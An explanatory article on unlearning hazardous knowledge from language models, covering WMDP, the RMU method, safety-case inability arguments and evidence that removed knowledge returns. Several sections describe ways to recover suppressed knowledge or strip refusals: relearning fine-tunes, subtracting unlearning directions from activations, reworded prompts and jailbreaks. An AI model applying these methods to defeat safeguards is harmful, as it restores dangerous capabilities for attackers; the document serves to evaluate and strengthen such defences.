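# Can a safety case rest on unlearning? Redundant storage, recovery tests and the filtering of training data

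## Background: hazardous knowledge, unlearning and safety cases

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or skills, while keeping the rest. Computer scientists first studied it for privacy, so that a company could honour a person's request to delete their data after a model had been trained on it. More recently, researchers have applied it to hazardous knowledge, such as biology that would help somebody make a weapon. If a developer could remove that knowledge from a model, they could argue that the model is safe because it no longer has it. This argument depends on the knowledge being gone, which is hard to check in a language model.

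### Weights, training and refusal

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to turn one list of numbers per token into another. These intermediate lists, called activations, exist only while the model processes a text, whereas the weights stay the same across texts. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token.

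Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, a developer runs a large body of text through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that came next a little more probable. The model learns most of what it knows at this stage, as a by-product of learning to predict text, and nobody decides where in the weights a given fact ends up. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune the model too, so it matters a great deal whether a developer keeps the model behind an interface or releases it as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and modify.

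A model learns to refuse during fine-tuning, but one that replies "I cannot help with that" may still hold every fact the question calls for. Proud and Fram (2026) point out in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals with a small fine-tuning run or a single targeted edit, since the capabilities underneath are still there. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself, so that little of it is left for an attacker who strips the refusals.

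The word "unlearning" covers two different tasks, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes separate names for them. Untraining cancels the influence of particular training examples, as when a user withdraws their data. Unlearning removes a kind of knowledge or behaviour, of which the available examples are only a sample. Hazardous knowledge calls for unlearning, because cancelling the influence of a hundred virology papers would achieve very little if the model could piece their content together from others.

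### WMDP, a public stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Researchers needed a way to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing any. They usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Their consortium of academics and technical consultants, led from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, spent more than $200,000 on writing the questions. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Each has four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores 25%.

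The questions are not meant to be dangerous in themselves. The question writers started from threat models, which describe the steps someone might take to carry out an attack, and then looked for knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of the dangerous part. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Li and colleagues dropped any that reviewers flagged as sensitive, but kept the 122 rejected biology questions as a private test set. One model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on the private set as on the public one, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for the sensitive ones, though it comes from one model and one method.

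Li and colleagues argue that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to put the facts together into a working plan. They also argue that a low score suggests the model lacks the knowledge needed to help. That inference is reasonable if nobody has tampered with the model. But if a developer has deliberately trained the model to score lower, whether it still has the knowledge is the point in dispute.

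WMDP does at least separate knowledge from refusal, as Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) show in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They gave two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, every WMDP question both with its four options and as an open-ended question without them. They ran the open version ten times on Llama and eight times on Qwen and counted refusals. Llama refused in about 10% of those runs and Qwen in just over 1%. Both models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, and their accuracy there was about the same on the questions they had refused in open form as on the others. The instruction to reply with a single letter accounts for most of the drop in refusals. On questions that Llama usually refused but could answer, adding the instruction cut the probability of a refusal's opening word from about 0.5 to about 0.05.

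So refusal training largely does not affect a WMDP score, which is desirable in a test of knowledge. For the same reason, a developer cannot infer from the score whether a model is safe or unsafe in normal use. A model may score well and still refuse hazardous requests. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting open-ended results alongside the multiple-choice ones.

### RMU step by step

Li and colleagues published the benchmark along with an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which remains a common baseline. RMU needs a forget set of text that represents the knowledge to remove and a retain set that represents the knowledge to keep. The forget set for biology consisted of the research papers from which the WMDP questions came, and the one for cybersecurity consisted of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. Neither the forget set nor the retain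 set included the questions themselves, because the aim was to remove a whole field of knowledge using a limited sample of it. The retain set was Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia articles.

The method works on activations at one fairly early layer, call it $\ell$. Before training starts, the developer makes a frozen copy of the model for reference and draws a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length one, which then stays fixed. Training lowers a loss with two parts. The forget part is

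$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_f$ is a passage from the forget set, $L_f$ is its length in tokens, and $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation that the model under training produces for token $t$ at layer $\ell$. The number $c$ sets the length of the target vector. Lowering this loss pushes the activations for every hazardous passage toward the same meaningless vector, which is usually much longer than a normal activation, and the later layers then have trouble extracting information from them. An earlier version of the method steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's. Li and colleagues found that the size of the push mattered but its direction hardly did, so they switched to a random direction.

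The retain part holds everything else in place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

On a harmless passage $x_r$ of $L_r$ tokens, it penalises any drift of the activations from those of the frozen copy. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of preservation relative to forgetting and was between 350 and 1,600 in the original experiments. Only the weights in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it change, and a few hundred training steps suffice, so the procedure takes very little compute compared with pretraining.

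The results of RMU looked striking in 2024. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Li and colleagues reported before and after RMU. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of general academic knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

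Scores on the hazardous questions fell most of the way to chance, while scores on the general exam barely changed. Chemistry is missing from these results because Li and colleagues doubted that unlearning it would justify the loss of general ability. Losses in some related subjects were much larger than the average. Zephyr's score on the virology part of MMLU dropped from 52.4 to 25.9, which is about chance, and its computer security score dropped from 65.0 to 45.0. College biology lost only about five points. Wikitext contains little that would help the method separate hazardous virology from ordinary virology. Li and colleagues had also assembled retain sets specific to each subject, but RMU worked better with text unlike the forget set, because training on similar text tended to restore the knowledge that was meant to be removed.

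To check whether the knowledge was still in the model, they also trained probes, small classifiers meant to read the right answer from a model's activations. These did only slightly better than chance. On one question from each field, they ran an automated search for strings that make a model comply. It succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but still produced gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. They concluded from the probes that RMU does more than hide information superficially. But a page later they write that, because the edit touches only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Later work has mostly supported this second view.

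### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as a maximum yearly probability of an accident that kills a thousand people. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds, including who can access the model and how. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until a convincing case shows otherwise.

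In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use the example of a robber and a diamond to explain several ways to argue that an AI system is safe. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail, which is like having control measures around the system, or because the robber does not steal, which is like trusting the system's behaviour. It may also be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. This is like an inability argument, which holds that the model cannot cause the harm even if someone removes all its restrictions. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which works through an example for cyberattacks, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) call inability arguments the simplest and best understood kind, and the kind developers mostly relied on at the time.

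To make one, a developer has experts set out how someone might use the model to do damage. The experts then choose proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which the model could do if it were able to help cause that damage. Clymer and colleagues give the example of scoring above 50% on questions about bioweapons development. The developer then has to show that the model fails these tasks, and still fails them after being fine-tuned to pass.

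Unlearning would supply that last premise. It takes Zephyr-7B's biology score from above the illustrative 50% line to well below it, and if the drop survived fine-tuning, a developer could offer it as evidence of inability. Unlearning becomes more attractive as models become more capable. Buhl and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working in the long run, as systems cross more dangerous thresholds, but a model that was excellent at nearly everything and ignorant of one narrow field might still support an inability argument about that field. This would not cover every danger, since many harmful strategies, as Clymer and colleagues note, depend on general skills such as persuasion that no one could remove without wrecking the model.

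Unlike the infant, who never learned to walk, an unlearned model did once learn the dangerous facts. Clymer and colleagues classify unlearning as a form of control. In their version, the developer erases the dangerous facts, keeps checking whether the model has relearned them, and erases them again if it has. This routine suits a company that keeps the weights on its own servers. Li and colleagues likewise intended RMU for a provider that would apply it after any fine-tuning by customers, just before serving the model. After an open release, nobody can repeat the erasure, so the original edit has to hold without further correction.

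### Three claims about an unlearned model

Developers and researchers say that a model "no longer knows" something on the basis of quite different findings, so it helps to distinguish three claims.

The weakest claim is that the model does not show the knowledge. Low WMDP scores and unhelpful answers to ordinary questions support it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, distinguishes methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to suppress it. Suppression stops the model from showing the knowledge while its weights still hold it, and can act on the input, the activations or the output scores. If users reach the model through an interface and see only its text, suppression may be all that a safety case needs, as long as it holds up against clever prompts.

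A stronger claim is that an attacker with a stated budget cannot recover the knowledge. The attack budget is the data, training steps, computing power and skill that the evaluator assumes the attacker has. Recovery means bringing back suppressed knowledge with fewer resources than learning it anew would take. RMU failed this test in 2024, when its developers, Li and colleagues, applied it to Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr, and then fine-tuned the model on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss levelled off. The fine-tuning restored the WMDP score. They reported this plainly and placed the case outside their threat model. By October 2026, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) had described a growing body of work in which edits of this sort do not survive later training.

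The strongest claim about the network itself is removal, meaning that the weights do not hold the knowledge and the model would have to learn it afresh. Good evidence for removal is scarce. *SoK* observes that true removal often requires changing all the parameters, which takes a lot of computation and tends to harm the model, and that irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee in any case. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) compared how unlearning methods affect a model's outputs and its internal representations. It found that most approximate methods only suppress the information, which stayed recoverable in the middle layers even where output tests had counted the unlearning as a success. One likely reason is redundant storage, where several parts of a network support the same knowledge and any one of them may be enough to produce it.

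More success at the weakest claim does not establish the strongest. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, concludes that across the field, stronger suppression need not mean better removal. Lowering a model's WMDP score from 31 to 25 would show that its answers are now no better than guesses, but not how many training steps would restore the old score.

Removal does not guarantee that an attacker will fail, either. A model whose weights hold none of the knowledge can still learn it from new training data, and this may not take long if the field is small and the attacker is well supplied. Removal only ensures that the attacker has to teach the model the knowledge from scratch. A safety case for open weights therefore has to establish the claim about what an attacker can achieve within a given budget, and removal would be one good reason to believe that claim.

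### A criterion for removal

Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, wrote the claim about budgets down as a pair of conditions that an edit must meet together. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, the conditions are:

$$\Delta U(\theta_0 \to \theta) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{f \in F}\;\max_{a \in A(B)}\; S_f\big(\mathrm{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau$$

The edit may remove only a limited amount of what the model should keep, and the hazardous score must stay low under the worst attack the budget allows, however the evaluator asks the questions.

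Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the weights after the edit. $\Delta U$ is the loss of retained skills from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest loss the developer will accept. In practice $\epsilon$ tends to be several limits. When Proud and Fram tried to remove the programming language Perl from a model, they allowed the pass rates in Python and Bash to fall by at most 0.10 each, and set a separate limit for general text.

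In the other condition, $B$ is the attack budget and $A(B)$ is the set of all attacks that fit within it. Each attack $a$ turns the edited weights $\theta$ into altered weights $a(\theta)$. Proud and Fram assume an attacker who holds the weights and can either fine-tune them or remove the internal direction that carries refusal. $F$ is the set of question formats, such as multiple choice, open questions, or a yes-or-no question about one candidate answer, and $S_f$ is the score on the target knowledge in format $f$. The two "max" signs together give the highest score over every combination of attack and format. The threshold $\tau$ is the highest score that still counts as safe, and on a four-option test like WMDP it must be above the 25% expected from guessing.

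The last term, "cast", refers to converting the weights to a different numerical precision. Training usually keeps weights at high precision, and developers then round them to a lower one for release. Rounding can erase very small changes, whether they come from the unlearning or the attack, so the evaluator must test the model in the form people will run.

Leaving the model unchanged counts as an attack with zero budget, so if $B$ is zero and $F$ contains a single format, the condition on the hazardous score reduces to an ordinary benchmark result. RMU on Zephyr-7B then passes any threshold above 31.2 in biology, but the cybersecurity result on Mistral-7B suggests that it would fail if the budget also allowed fine-tuning on the forget set. The bound on damage is just as sensitive to which skills the developer chooses to keep. The model loses only one point on MMLU as a whole, but it loses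 half its score on virology, which matters if the developer lists virology among those skills.

At the other extreme, no edit can pass, because an attacker with enough computing power can train a new model from nothing. Proud and Fram accept for this reason that no change to the weights makes recovery impossible, so the practical goal is to make it require more resources. A statement that a model has "unlearned" something is therefore incomplete without a value for $B$, which has to come from the safety case's account of who might attack and with what means. Goemans and colleagues build each of their risk models around a named type of attacker, such as a person with no technical expertise. They also warn that a developer cannot take back an openly released model, so its safety case requires more foresight than one for a model that stays on a company's servers. For unlearning, this means that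 $B$ has to cover the cheaper computing and better attack methods of later years as well as those available at release.

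## How redundant storage lets removed knowledge return

Redundant storage would explain why brief fine-tuning can bring unlearned knowledge back. On this account, an edit disables some of the parts of the model that support a fact, and the rest need only a little strengthening before the answer returns. Experiments support parts of this account, but they also point to a simpler possibility, that many edits leave the stored fact intact and only stop the model from producing it.

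### A toy example

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before it assigns probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a question correctly when the right answer's logit is at least 2 points ahead of the runner-up's. Ten components of the network each add 0.5 to this lead, for a total of 5. An unlearning edit disables seven of them. The other three add only 1.5, so the model gets the question wrong.

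Someone then fine-tunes the model, strengthening the three surviving components by 40%. Each now adds 0.7, which raises the lead to 2.1 and brings back the right answer, even though the seven silenced components still contribute nothing. The same 40% increase would not help a model that never learned the fact, because it has no components that contribute to the lead. That model would have to gain the full 2 points, while the unlearned model needed only 0.5 more.

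A benchmark score would change only once as the ten components are silenced. Silencing six leaves a lead of exactly 2, so the score stays the same. Silencing the seventh makes the answer wrong, and silencing the last three does not change the score again. A model with three surviving components therefore gets the same score as a model with none, although the first is far easier to restore.

The developer could silence all ten, but the same components usually help with other knowledge too. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) measured the effect of this sharing in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia, varying how much internal structure biology shared with other subjects, and then unlearned biology from each model with three methods. Under two of the methods, one of them RMU, damage to other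 subjects was about a quarter as large in the models with the least sharing as in the model with the most, for the same amount of forgetting. Under the third method, the damage was lower by a factor of only about 1.3, and the error margins overlapped. A developer who wants to keep the model useful therefore has a reason to stop before silencing all ten components.

### Later layers make up for missing ones

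The toy example adds up the components' contributions. This is roughly right for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, because each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its logits from the final total. But the example also assumes that the remaining components behave the same when others stop contributing, which may not be true in real networks.

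McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much its output added directly to the logit of the model's top answer. They then knocked the layer out, by replacing its output with its output from other prompts, and measured how far the logit fell. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because losing a layer may also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In their examples, when they knocked out one attention layer (the part that moves information between tokens), another one shortly after it contributed more.

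These reactions were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit without any retraining. At that rate, silencing one component in the toy example would remove 0.15 of the lead instead of 0.5. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break parts of a network and so favour networks that can compensate, but they call this conjecture. They ruled out the explanation that networks learn to compensate because developers randomly switch parts off during training, since this model was trained without that technique.

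Part of the compensation comes from late MLP layers, the blocks that process each token separately, rather than from spare copies of the fact. These layers normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less after a knockout. At layer 23 this accounted for almost all of the reaction. The experiment removed only one layer at a time, so the 70% figure may not apply to an edit that weakens many layers at once. But the experiment does show that a layer may be important even if knocking it out changes little.

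### Concepts that reappear in other neurons

Retraining gives a network more room to reorganise. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small language models to pick out the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then deleted the half of each model's neurons whose responses differed most between place names and other words, and retrained the model on the same task. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, the deletion cut the F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed names and false alarms) from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, the score had recovered to 0.915.

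The concept had also moved. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to places, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and the largest share, 20%, was two layers earlier. One neuron that had responded to words like "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus". The neurons that took over tended to already represent something similar, although Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a definite link.

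The experiment cannot show that surviving components grew stronger, as they did in the toy example, although the result looks consistent with that. Lo and colleagues retrained the models on the original data, nearly 15,000 labelled sentences. The models had needed only three passes to learn the task originally, so two may have been enough to teach them most of it again. The results for another of the models, DistilGPT2, also cast doubt on the ranking that was supposed to find the neurons that mattered. Deleting the half of its neurons that ranked highest for places lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

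### Locating a fact does not show where to edit

A developer who knew where a model stored a fact might hope to delete it there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing the location helps with editing, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they scrambled the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. If the answer returned, those layers carried information about it. Separately, they edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and recorded how well each edit worked.

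With the main editing method, the probability of the new answer rose by more than 96% of the maximum possible rise at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the fact's apparent location raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where this method normally operates, edits worked slightly less well on facts that seemed to be stored there. Hase and colleagues also tried other versions of the task, including erasing a fact. In one of them, the fact's apparent location helped explain success, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

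Editing a layer that does not seem to hold a fact can therefore change the model's answer. This would happen if several places could each determine the answer, or if the edit overrode a fact that stayed intact in another layer. Either way, a changed answer is poor evidence that the edit changed the fact where it is stored.

Some unlearning methods also assume that knowledge has a specific location. They change only the parameters that appear to hold the target knowledge, hoping to limit damage elsewhere. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this idea in controlled experiments and concluded that changing the identified parameters does not reliably remove the knowledge. The methods for locating facts might be inaccurate, but this is hard to check because researchers seldom know where a fact is stored and can only compare one locating method with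 another. *LACUNA* (2026) addresses this problem by fixing which parameters will store a set of facts before the model sees them, so that locating methods can be compared against a known answer.

Where knowledge is stored may still matter for some concepts. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified hundreds of "concept vectors", parameter vectors that each encode a concrete concept, in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but deleting them directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models harder to attack. Deleting one vector would not remove a concept if the model held many full copies of every concept.

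Redundancy probably varies from fact to fact, and resistance to unlearning certainly does. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal pathways to predict which facts would be hard to unlearn. The hard ones relied on longer pathways that extended into the late layers. Unlearning was on average 14 points less effective on a forget set made up of these facts than on the standard one. They measured how hard facts were to forget, not how easily they came back, but their result is a reason to look beyond an average score, which may hide a minority of facts that resist unlearning.

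### Why fine-tuning undoes some changes faster than others

A more recent account is based on activations instead of where facts are stored. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text. Each activation has thousands of numbers, but across the text the activations varied mostly along a few directions. Xiao and colleagues call these directions the dominant components and think they carry patterns that many passages share. The minor components are the many other directions, each with little variation, and they seem to carry details specific to individual passages.

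Unlearning mostly moved the activations along the dominant components. When Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on part of the forget set, it often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along minor components. They derive a formula for this from a simplified, linear model of training:

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $R_k$ is the fraction of the change along direction $k$ that fine-tuning has reversed after $T$ steps, $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that direction, and $c$ is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time fine-tuning has reversed 95% of the change along the high-variance direction, it has reversed only about 3% along the low-variance one. Intuitively, almost any related passage pushes the high-variance directions back the same way, so the pushes add up, while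 the pushes along low-variance directions differ between passages and largely cancel.

On this account, relearning works because the edit made its changes where they are easiest to reverse, not because it left minor components alone. Xiao and colleagues therefore designed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which subtracts the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that the loss acts on the minor ones. A developer can add MCU to RMU or to MLP Breaking, which turns the outputs of MLP layers on forget-set text away from their original direction. They also combined MCU with CIR, which filters shared directions out of each weight update, and compared it with SAM, which looks for weights whose behaviour changes little under small disturbances.

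To test these methods, they unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on 80% of them, and measured accuracy on the other 20%. The table shows that accuracy, in per cent, before and after fine-tuning. The original model scored 57.6 in cybersecurity and 64.0 in biology.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 |
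| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 |

MCU alone barely helps. It makes a clear difference only when added to CIR, and even then SAM does better in cybersecurity. This fits poorly with the theory, which implies that moving the loss away from the dominant components should help a lot by itself. Xiao and colleagues note that MCU cannot strictly confine the resulting changes to the minor components, which may explain the weak result. The theory gets better support from a comparison of which directions they subtracted. Cybersecurity accuracy after fine-tuning was 31.6% when they subtracted the dominant directions, and about 37% when they subtracted the same number of middle-ranked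 or random ones. But the samples are small. The two sets contain 203 and 144 questions, so the 20% held back for testing is about 40 questions in cybersecurity and 29 in biology, and a handful of questions could account for a gap of a few points.

### Facts that return without any training

The most direct evidence that the knowledge is still there comes from *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026). The researchers taught two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, facts about 200 fictional authors in one of five languages. They then made the models unlearn two of the fictional authors, mainly by training them to prefer "I don't know" to the right answer. When they compared Qwen's activations before and after unlearning, the early and middle layers still represented a question and its translation in much the same way. The main differences appeared in the late layers,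 which turn internal representations into words. For Chinese questions, however, another analysis could already distinguish the model before unlearning from the model after it at layer 10.

Even before unlearning, Qwen often failed to express facts it had stored. After learning facts about the authors in Turkish, it scored 99 on questions in Turkish but only 11 on the same questions in English. Telling it to reply in Turkish raised its score on the English questions by 33 points. Unlearning in English, where it could hardly answer, lowered its Turkish score by 55 points, which suggests that the two languages draw on shared representations.

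Xiang and colleagues then tried to reverse the unlearning without changing any weights. They took the model from before the unlearning, made it unlearn a different group of authors, and recorded how its activations shifted on English questions about that group. This gave them a direction for each layer that represents unlearning in general and contains none of the facts they wanted back. They then subtracted these directions from the activations of the first unlearned model in a few neighbouring layers. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, and also brought back some answers in the other languages. Random directions of the same size had much less effect.

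These percentages are closer to a worst case than a typical one, because Xiang and colleagues tuned the intervention's strength on the forgotten facts. They had also taught the model those facts by fine-tuning, and a model may store what it learns in pretraining differently. But the model cannot have relearned the answers, because nobody trained it after the unlearning.

### Three explanations of recovery

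Researchers can explain recovery in at least three ways, and the toy example can illustrate each. If there are *surviving copies*, the edit silenced seven components, and fine-tuning strengthens the other three. If there is a *blocked readout*, all ten components still add their 5 points, but the edit introduced something that subtracts 4. Halving this obstacle restores the lead to 3, and if the same obstacle suppresses a thousand other facts, they may return too. If there is *new learning*, the edit removed everything, but the model still knows so much about related matters that it picks up the fact quickly when it meets it again. These explanations lead to different predictions:

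| | Surviving copies | Blocked readout | New learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts absent from the fine-tuning data | Some return, if they share components with facts in the data | Many return together | Return only if the model can infer them |
| Changing activations without training | May help, if it amplifies the survivors | Restores answers | Does not help |
| A similar model that never had the facts | Learns them more slowly | Learns them more slowly | Learns them about as fast |
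| Source of the answer after recovery | The components that the edit missed | The original components | New or repurposed components |

New learning cannot explain the results of Xiang and colleagues, and it poorly explains one result from Xiao and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues used RMU to unlearn the dates of twentieth-century events, which lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 33.0%. Fine-tuning on the dates of some events raised accuracy on the others to 64.3%, although the date of one event usually reveals little about the date of another. New learning could still explain the results of the pruning experiment by Lo and colleagues, and of any test that fine-tunes a model on the same facts used to evaluate it. To rule it out in those cases, an evaluator needs a never-trained control, a comparable model that never saw the hazardous data.

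For common unlearning methods, the evidence favours a blocked readout over surviving copies, although this question is harder to settle. Using a single direction derived from other facts, Xiang and colleagues restored much of the knowledge they had unlearned. Hong and colleagues found that unlearning hardly changed the parameters that encoded a concept. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models, the activations moved back along the dominant components toward their earlier values, as expected if the original route had reopened. McGrath and colleagues found that networks can partly compensate for a missing part, but they did not study unlearned models.

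Which explanation applies may depend on the edit. If an edit leaves the stored fact in place, an attacker can try to unblock it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) therefore argues that developers should edit the layers where the model looks a fact up instead of the later layers that extract the answer, since attackers could find another way to extract knowledge that still flows through the network. Redundancy matters once an edit destroys part of the store, because other components may hold the same fact or be close enough to take it over. A developer who replaces an edit that only blocked extraction with one that targets the stored fact therefore has to test for recovery again.

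## Testing for surviving knowledge without retraining the model

Fine-tuning a model to reveal surviving knowledge can instead teach it the answers. Tests that involve no training mostly avoid this problem. The easiest ones only change the question. Rounding the weights or reading activations requires a copy of the model, and the most demanding tests also require the model from before the unlearning. Any test that finds no knowledge is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because it rules out only one way of reaching it.

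### Changing the question

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied an early set of tests to a version of Llama-2-7B that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. The fine-tuning used passages in which generic wording replaced the details of the stories. Eldan and Russinovich had measured forgetting with a "familiarity" score, for which GPT-4 rated how much the model's continuation of a passage revealed about the books. Unlearning cut this score by 77%.

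When Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions instead, the gap between the unlearned model and the original nearly disappeared. The unlearned model did only slightly worse on questions with two options, and slightly better on short-answer questions. They suspect that the familiarity score overstated how well the method worked, because the score depends on the model using words from the books, which the fine-tuning had taught it to avoid. A two-option question needs only an "A" or a "B".

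Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian revealed little, but the test had little chance of finding hidden knowledge because familiarity dropped sharply in the original model too. A test in another language is informative only if the original model does well in that language. Adding the opening lines of the first book, or a summary of the series, raised the unlearned model's familiarity. Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, but a summary that mentions Hogwarts and Voldemort makes it easier for a model to sound familiar with the books.

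Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, report that simple prompting strategies raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750%. An increase that large multiplies the score by 18.5, so the original score must have been below 5.5%, while guessing on a four-option test gives 25%. A model scoring that far below chance is probably failing to give usable answers, and worked examples in the prompt may help simply by showing it the format rather than by recovering knowledge.

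Questions can also be reworded systematically. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) deleted each word of a question in turn and measured how much each deletion lowered the probability of the original model's answer. They then asked the unlearned model the same question with an added instruction to focus on the words that had mattered most. This recovered much of the lost knowledge for six unlearning methods, including answers to WMDP biology questions.

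Their procedure tries several sets of keywords per question, which makes a correct answer by luck more likely. Someone who guesses independently among four options has a 58% chance of being right at least once in three attempts. The same problem affects any evaluation that reports a model's best result. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) scores each unlearned model by its highest accuracy across a varied set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This measure suits a safety case, since an attacker would also use whichever prompt worked best. But a model that guesses at random each time would reach about 33% on the best of 20 prompts with a set of 100 questions, and about 27% with all 1,273 WMDP biology questions. An evaluator should therefore use the full set where possible, and give a control model the same number of attempts.

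### What a letter answer measures

Evaluators usually score WMDP by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. This yields an answer even from a model that would refuse or produce gibberish if it wrote freely. Epifantsev and colleagues found that ordinary chat models almost never refuse in this format, and they looked inside the models to find out why. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the correct letter rises steeply between layers 15 and 18. When the same model refuses an open-ended question, the probability of the refusal's first word builds up gradually from about layer 11.

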